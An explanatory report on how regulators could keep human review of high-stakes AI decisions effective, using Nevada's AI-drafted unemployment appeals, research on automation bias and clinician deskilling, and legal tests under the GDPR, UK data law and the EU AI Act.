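# What Regulators Could Require to Keep Human Oversight of High-Stakes AI Decisions Effective

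## Who oversees AI decisions and what the job requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can change or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it most for high-stakes decisions, those that seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income, work, housing or legal rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit solely automated decisions, in which no person has a meaningful part, and to keep room for human discretion. Oversight works only if the person can tell a wrong output from a right one. That ability can weaken, because people tend to follow a machine even when it is wrong (automation bias) and lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling). Regulators therefore have to decide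 what to require of hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies to keep oversight effective.

### An unemployment appeal in Nevada

A Nevada worker who is refused unemployment benefits can appeal to the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), where a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing over Zoom. The transcript then goes into a Google AI tool, which compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law and drafts a recommended decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The referee checks the findings and the law, approves or edits the draft, and signs it.

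DETR is the deployer here, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Google is the provider, which develops and supplies the system (called the "developer" in US state laws). The referee is the reviewer, the person whose task is to check the output and accept, change or reject it. The referee's job is demanding on paper. The State of Nevada's job description calls for findings of fact, reasons and, where evidence conflicts, an explanation of why the referee believed one party over the other.

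In March 2026 DETR was weeks away from using the tool on live appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and the human check would add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents in the file. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had since been fixed. A tool that only just met the contract would still produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, and the referees would have to find them.

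Much depends on that check because the later ones are narrower. Nevada DETR's *Appeals Handbook* lists two further stages, a Board of Review and then a court. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 612.515* (2021) allows a party to insist on the Board's review only if the referee reversed or modified the agency's first determination. Our worker, whose refusal the referee upheld, can only request it. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Section 612.530* requires the court to accept the Board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. If the draft left out a document and the referee missed the gap, it is quite possible that nobody will look for the document later.

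### Forms of oversight

The Nevada referee approves each case, so nothing takes effect until a person acts. This form of oversight becomes hard to sustain as the number of cases grows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to inform interface design and did not measure accuracy, but they do show that people given many outputs to review often try to check them all by default.

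Some deployers use software to decide where reviewers should look first. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada's food-assistance programme has a system that gives possible errors a risk score, so that caseworkers can start with the most likely mistakes. This saves time, but caseworkers may never review an error with a low score.

Under monitoring with power to intervene, the system acts and its output stands unless the person steps in. Safety drivers in self-driving cars work this way. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. A benefits agency would use the same form of oversight if its software issued refusals directly while a supervisor watched a dashboard and could halt the run.

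Review on appeal happens only when the person affected knows enough, and has the energy, to object. Nevada has put its AI tool inside the appeals process, so a procedure meant to correct the agency's first decision now includes an AI output that also needs checking.

Overseers can also supervise the whole system by sampling its decisions and their outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "systemic" layer from real-time checks on single outputs, and add a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. Some faults, such as treating one group worse than another, show up only across many decisions. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. Blake reported that when the state later reviewed over 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93 percent involved no fraud.

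A deployer can combine these forms, and Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often has to be spread across several people. But adding people does not automatically add checking. In a hiring example, the same researchers found that having two designated overseers risked blurring who was responsible. Nevada officials say that two state workers take part in each appeal, but whether the appeal is checked twice depends on what each worker has to do.

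### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if the reviewer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To illustrate these four conditions, suppose the Nevada worker quit for health reasons and a doctor's letter in the file proves it, but the AI draft doesn't take the letter into account.

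Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. The referee must be able to reject the draft, and the rejection must take effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Poland's job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the European Union paper. A referee in that position could see that the refusal was wrong and still be unable to get the worker paid.

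Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what is wrong and what to do about it. A referee who reads only the draft will probably think it is complete, because nothing in the text shows what was left out. Gaube and colleagues identify three requirements. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Putting the letter on the screen meets only the first requirement. The referee may not open it, or may not know how the law treats people who quit because of illness.

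A referee who has the authority and the file can still fail for lack of self-control, which Sterz and colleagues use to mean being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. Their examples of what can undermine it are severe sleep deprivation and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Late in a day of reviewing thirty drafts, nearly all of them correct, even a conscientious referee may look at the letter without taking it in.

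The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The European Union paper recounts that performance targets rewarded volume and many employees passed notices through without proper review. The Nevada Revised Statutes (2021) bar referees from appeals in which they have a direct or indirect interest, but pressure to clear cases is a different problem. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argued in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will come to look like the bottleneck. Driscoll offers no evidence from inside DETR for this prediction, but Robodebt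 suggests it is plausible.

The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and their wording is deliberately loose. Sterz and colleagues hold that "sufficient" knowledge depends on the setting, that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that how much is enough remains an open question. This makes the list good for diagnosing a failed review but less useful as a legal standard, because a deployer could claim that its referees meet all four conditions without anyone finding out whether they would have caught the missing letter.

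### Capacity and presence

Oversight capacity is the ability of reviewers, under real working conditions, to detect a wrong AI output in time and stop or correct it. Unlike the presence of a reviewer, it can be measured. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer can err by missing a bad output or by rejecting a good one (a false alarm).

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the referees catch 60 of them but also reject 45 of the 900 correct drafts. Their override rate, the share of outputs they change or reject, is 10.5 percent, close to the tool's 10 percent error rate, even though 40 wrong drafts have gone out. If every rejected correct draft also leads to a wrong decision, the total is 85 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without referees.

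Public agencies tend to report that humans are involved in AI-assisted decisions, but not how well they catch the AI's errors. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, says that referees keep full authority over every decision and that turnaround time fell by up to 75 percent, but gives no figure for wrong drafts caught. Michigan says that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every food-assistance decision, but according to Blake, the state has not disclosed how often its AI tool flags a case incorrectly. In July 2026, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, also reported a congresswoman's account of employees who said the tools were producing incorrect information. None of this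 shows that the reviewers in these agencies are failing, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether they are.

### What oversight is for besides accuracy

Lawmakers also want a person involved for reasons that have little to do with error rates. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists corrective roles alongside several others, including justifying decisions, protecting dignity, being accountable and slowing the process down ("friction"). It also names a "stand-in" role, in which the person mainly serves as proof that someone has acted on the risks, and a "warm body" role, which preserves a human job.

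Accountability means that someone has to explain the decision and answer for it. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is morally responsible only with causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they caution that legal responsibility may follow other rules. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still take the blame, which shields the technological system. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Reviewers seem to sense when they are in this position. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

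Dignity and the chance to be heard matter even when the result would be the same. The worker in Nevada gets to tell their story to a person who can ask questions and judge whether a witness is believable, a task that DETR says stays with its referees. US courts assess such procedures using the test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss and the government's interest in efficiency. Nevada holds the hearing before the AI draft, so the worker is heard, but the value of this depends on whether what the referee heard can still change the draft. The state does not ask claimants for consent before putting their appeals through the tool, and State Senator Dina Neal has objected to this.

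These purposes can require different work from the overseer. Signing takes seconds and gives the public someone to hold accountable, while finding the missing letter requires the file, some legal knowledge and perhaps half an hour. If a rule does not state its purpose, deployers have reason to serve only the easiest one.

### What a regulator could require

A law can define meaningful human review, broadly, as review by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different result, and refuse to count anything less. It can require deployers to train reviewers, and it can set a practice minimum, which is the number of cases or hours reviewers must do by hand in each period to stay qualified. It can also require competence tests, which either measure how reviewers perform with the AI switched off or use seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real or test cases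 to see who catches them. Regulators can cap caseloads, protect reviewers who disagree with the system, and prohibit the automation of certain decisions. They can also make the deployer or provider liable when oversight fails, so that liability does not fall on the reviewer who signed off on the decision.

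## How reviewers lose the ability to catch errors

Suppose the Nevada referee signs the draft that left out the doctor's letter. The referee may have trusted the draft because the last forty were right (automation bias). Or the referee may have once known how the law treats people who quit because of illness, but forgotten after two years of editing drafts instead of writing decisions (deskilling). Thirty drafts may have been waiting, leaving no time to open the file. Or the draft may have relied on a comparison with thousands of earlier cases that no referee could check. All of these would appear the same way in the agency's records, as a wrong decision signed by the referee.

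A regulator needs to know why a reviewer missed an error, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. If the reviewer has only four minutes per file, a refresher course on the law won't help, but a smaller caseload might. One way to find the cause is to change one working condition at a time and see whether the reviewer then finds the error.

| Cause | What lets the reviewer find the error | Remedy this points to |
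|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Hiding the AI output | Reviewers reach their own view before seeing it |
| Deskilling | A period of renewed practice | Regular work without AI |
| Too many cases | More time per case | Fewer cases per reviewer |
| Output beyond the reviewer's competence | None of the above | A different kind of check, or no automation |

Real cases are messier, since a tired reviewer is also more likely to lean on the machine.

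### Bainbridge's irony

Concern about deskilling long predates current AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When machines take over routine work, operators do it less often and gradually lose both their skill and their feel for what the process is doing. Designers still rely on them for the unusual cases the machine cannot handle. Operators therefore get the hardest work with the least practice, and the mismatch grows as the machine improves.

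*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes losing awareness of a situation from losing a skill. A good briefing may restore awareness in minutes. Rebuilding a skill takes training, which doesn't improve decisions made before it takes effect.

Bainbridge's problem is worse in AI review than in a control room. A control-room operator often takes over because the machine has stopped or an alarm has gone off. The Nevada referee gets no alarm when a draft omits a letter, and so needs the skill in every case to find the drafts that need correcting.

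Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their subject is AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person for approval along the way. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). They look for less evidence and consider fewer alternatives, so they get less practice in the critical thinking that approval is supposed to involve. For example, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

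This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays or code. It also doesn't separate tiredness, over-trust and loss of skill. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis about caseworkers and loan officers, but the evidence does not come from measuring them. Gan and Gan add an economic reason to expect the same result. The better a tool works, the less an organisation gains day to day from keeping its staff in practice.

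### Automation bias

Automation bias can affect even reviewers who have kept their skills. When a system is usually right, checking rarely finds an error, so people check less and are unprepared when the system is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues reproduced this sequence with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very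 experienced readers.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the same thing happens in a hospital, because the AI was simulated and no patient depended on the readings. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The higher error rate could have raised or lowered the percentages, since readers who see frequent errors may grow more suspicious than they would be of a system that errs once a week.

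*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Each participant in a crossover study works both with and without the AI, which makes it easier to see when the AI misled someone. But the figure is a share of errors rather than of all cases. If an AI tool cut a hospital's errors from 200 to 100 and automation bias caused 45 of those that remained, patients would still be better off with the tool.

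People also miss what the system fails to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reports, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. But a low risk score works much like a missing prompt, so the result still matters for any agency that uses such scores to direct its caseworkers' attention.

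Fewer experiments have used real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. Half the cases contained at least one false AI finding, and these swayed the inexperienced readers most. So the effect has the same direction outside simulations, though its size remains very uncertain with only nine readers.

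The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This suggests that a second human reviewer will help less if that person sees the first one's conclusion before forming a view. Knowing about AI's faults doesn't reliably protect physicians from bad advice, since those who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice.

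AI assistance can still improve decisions overall despite these problems. A Swedish trial with 105,934 participants compared AI-supported mammography screening with the standard practice of two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44 percent. They were presumably subject to automation bias too, but the tool helped them more often than it misled them.

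### Deskilling and the colonoscopy studies

To detect deskilling, researchers have to switch the AI off and measure unaided performance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four endoscopy centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

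In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, they then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four centres, and the association held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

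The study was observational. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could also have affected the result. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule out others. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors had started to hurry. They therefore could not rule out caseload, rather than deskilling, as the explanation.

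On days when they used AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is puzzling because a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the endoscopists had become so much worse at finding adenomas that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

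The speed of the change also counts against deskilling. In arguing against other trends over time as an explanation, Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. The doctors were also still doing almost half of their procedures without AI. A drop in attention seems more plausible, and the researchers themselves suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is closer to automation bias that persists after the AI is switched off, and extra practice may not cure it.

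In a letter to the journal, other doctors (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more benign reading, which they called "skill reallocation". They suggested that when AI looks for polyps, endoscopists may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The study did not directly measure where the doctors' effort went, though the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

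Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori is an author of both this paper and the Polish one. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse on this measure, five improved and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

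*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

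Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because of timing. They tested doctors after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be real but temporary. This doesn't explain the Japanese result, because AI remained in use there throughout. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that ordinary learning over the three years of the Japanese study could hide a loss. The Norwegian study could have missed a modest decline too, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes reductions of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp. Of the three studies, one found a substantial fall in unaided detection and two did not, and the fall has several possible explanations besides lost skill.

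### Too many cases per reviewer

A reviewer who knows the subject well and is suitably skeptical of the machine can still run out of time. At the 10 to 30 minutes per draft that Nevada officials expected, checking thirty drafts takes between five and fifteen hours. If a referee has that many drafts in a day, the schedule determines how thoroughly each one can be checked.

AI tends to overload reviewers because it speeds up production more than checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe the extreme case of AI agents, which generate plans, intermediate results and reasoning faster than any supervisor can read them. People under this pressure fall back on shortcuts, which is one way a heavy caseload leads to automation bias.

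Hiring more reviewers may not help if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review that doesn't depend on AI. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent. The list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach the decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent. The average load per area chair therefore rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A benefits agency could likewise double its first-line checkers but still have the same few lawyers settling every disputed draft.

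The Swedish mammography trial shows that AI can also reduce reviewers' workload, but the researchers measured whether detection held up. An employer who uses the time saved to assign each reviewer more cases would need to measure detection again.

### Output beyond the reviewer's competence

Even without deskilling, reviewers can fall behind because the systems they check improve. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts with PhDs score about 65 percent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that the strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39 percent in late 2023 and that the leading model reached about 94 percent by 2026. Exam questions differ from benefit appeals, but reviewers will increasingly have to check systems that are better than they are at part of the job.

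In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases using either ordinary reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians could not easily tell when to accept the model's advice. A mark on a mammogram is easier to check because the radiologist can look at the spot.

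Suppose a system decides 92 of 100 cases correctly and a reviewer working alone would get 74 right. If the reviewer overrules the system whenever they disagree, only 74 decisions will be correct. If the reviewer accepts every decision, 92 will be correct, but the reviewer will catch none of the system's eight errors. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the system will be right at least three times as often as the reviewer. Deferring is therefore sensible in any single case, and reviewers who do so are not necessarily biased or lazy, but they provide little oversight.

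However, a reviewer can be competent to catch some kinds of error but not others. Gaube and colleagues argue that error detection depends on how detectable the error is as well as on what the overseer can do. A referee who could never match the AI's knowledge of past decisions can still check whether the draft mentions every document in the file. Regulators could ask which errors the reviewer is there to catch, and whether a person in that job can catch them.

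Reviewers who see one case at a time cannot catch some errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that the clinicians who received those alerts could not judge the model's performance across a population. More practice or more time per patient would not have enabled them to do so.

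### People who never acquire the skill

The endoscopists in the Polish study had decades of experience. A referee hired next year may never write a decision from scratch, and a rule requiring practice to maintain skill will not help someone who never developed it.

According to Gan and Gan, an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) showed that AI assistance can affect how well people learn a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and that the outcome varied with how they interacted with the assistant. The experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced programmers lose what they know, or whether the learners would later miss errors in code written by AI.

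In medicine, few measurements back up concerns about AI's effect on trainees' skills. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where AI became available and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent elsewhere. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an accompanying editorial warned that the device could be a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until they have to work without it. The study could not test this because it measured doctors' performance with AI available.

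The Norwegian trial tested this in a limited way. Its seven inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before AI was introduced, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. Once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same in the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that AI erodes the skills of less experienced doctors. But beginners normally improve over such a period, and the trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, so AI could have kept these doctors from improving without the trial detecting it. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. All seven had done at least 100 before the study began, so none had learned the procedure with AI from the start.

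### Assistance that preserves or improves skill

Shen and Tamkin found that results varied with the style of interaction. This matters for regulation because it suggests that the damage isn't inherent in using AI. The Japanese endoscopists with high detection rates improved at unaided work over three years in which AI was present at their workplace. We don't know whether the AI contributed to their improvement, but it didn't prevent it.

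Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's marks or see both together may affect how well they keep their skills. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on detecting lung nodules, reports that reading first added about 78 seconds per case on average, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The meta-analysis argues that reading first preserves radiologists' diagnostic skills because they still make a full diagnosis each time. That is plausible, and reading first would also guard against automation bias, but the reading times do not show whether skills last longer.

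Reviewers can also practise without live cases. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases found in routine work. For instance, a referee could practise on closed appeals, but would learn little about unusual evidence if the agency picked only straightforward ones.

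### Which professions have data

The best-supported claim is that people, including experts, tend to follow wrong advice from a system they trust. The experiments are small, and Sánchez grades each one as a signal rather than a demonstrated fact, but their results agree across different tasks and levels of experience. How often this happens in ordinary work is much less certain. The claim that AI use causes a lasting loss of skill is still an inference from Bainbridge's argument, research on how skills fade without use, and one contested study of colonoscopy.

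Data on unaided performance exist for very few occupations. Gan and Gan identify two professions, medicine and aviation, in which researchers have observed unaided performance weaken under routine automation. The evidence in medicine is the Polish colonoscopy study, and the evidence in aviation concerns pilots' manual flying. Even within medicine, the data have large gaps. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* offers an international survey of how specialists who perform lung procedures perceive the risk, but the survey does not measure their skills.

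There is no comparable data on the people laws about high-stakes decisions often rely on, such as benefits referees, recruiters, loan officers and insurance claims handlers. It would be a mistake to assume that their skills decline at the rate reported for Polish endoscopists, or that they don't decline at all. The data also get harder to collect with time, because an agency can't show that referees have lost a skill unless it knows how well they did before the AI arrived. Once every referee has worked with the AI for a few years, it is too late to measure that.

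## Legal tests of whether a human review is real

Most laws on automated decisions test whether a person took enough part in a decision for it to count as a human one. They rarely measure how many errors the reviewer catches. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a technology office for London's councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two uses of this test in British data protection law. The first is to determine whether a decision was "solely automated", which triggers extra safeguards. The second is to assess human review, which is one of the safeguards the organisation must then offer.

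Organisations therefore have a reason to call their reviewers' work meaningful, because a decision that counts as human often escapes the safeguards. If such a law applied to the Nevada worker's appeal, the first issue would be whether the referee's signature made the refusal a human decision. Perhaps no one would ask whether the referee was still able to notice the missing doctor's letter.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

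The best-known test is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and insist that a human intervene.

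Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token human review doesn't exempt a decision. Under the guidelines, a bank couldn't avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "approve" on every output, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't explain how an organisation would show that a reviewer is competent.

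In the SCHUFA case, the algorithm and the human decision-maker belonged to different companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company gave only a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision about OQ.

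The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender usually can't explain how the score came about, and the credit agency would have no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

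The judgment makes the weight of the score matter more than the presence of a loan officer. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a poor score. A loan officer's authority to ignore the score would make little difference if no officer ever used it. But the judgment sets no threshold for "draws strongly", and agreement between officer and score is hard to interpret. If a score is right for 95 of 100 applicants, an officer who checks every file perfectly will agree with it 95 times, while one who simply copies it will agree 100 times.

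The Dutch litigation over Uber concerned reviewers inside the company. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, after the company closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity, a specialised team investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made these decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than purely symbolic.

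A two-person check therefore satisfied the first court but not the second, largely because the second expected more proof from Uber. This fits the GDPR's general principle that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. An organisation can't safely rely on a written procedure alone, so it also needs evidence of how its employees handled the cases.

### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

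Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect in February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

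Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. To make such decisions with other personal data, organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent, but they must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These include telling people about the decision, letting them respond to it and contest it, and giving them access to human intervention. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A minister could use this power to require proof of a reviewer's competence or to approve a fairly superficial check.

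For now, organisations mostly judge for themselves whether their decisions are solely automated, and they may get it wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, the regulator concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to give a national rate, but an employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved won't think to offer rejected applicants a human review.

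UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights into whether existing law was enough to protect human rights as organisations develop and use AI, and what regulation might be needed. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the committee in November 2025 that the government's approach and the 2025 Act had "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions. That is an advocate's word, and the Act did keep the right to human intervention. But it moved much of the protection from before the decision to after it, so protection depends more on people knowing they can object.

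The committee reported on 14 September 2026 and concluded that protecting human rights required an AI bill. The government made no commitments by its deadline for responding, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. For most decisions, British law therefore still depends on the phrase "meaningful human involvement", and the Act doesn't mention the reviewer's skill.

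### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classifies as high-risk, whether or not the system's decisions count as automated. These systems include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Lawmakers have postponed the requirement until at least December 2027.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to reject the output or stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, since bad advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

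Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification helps prevent the second reviewer from simply following the first.

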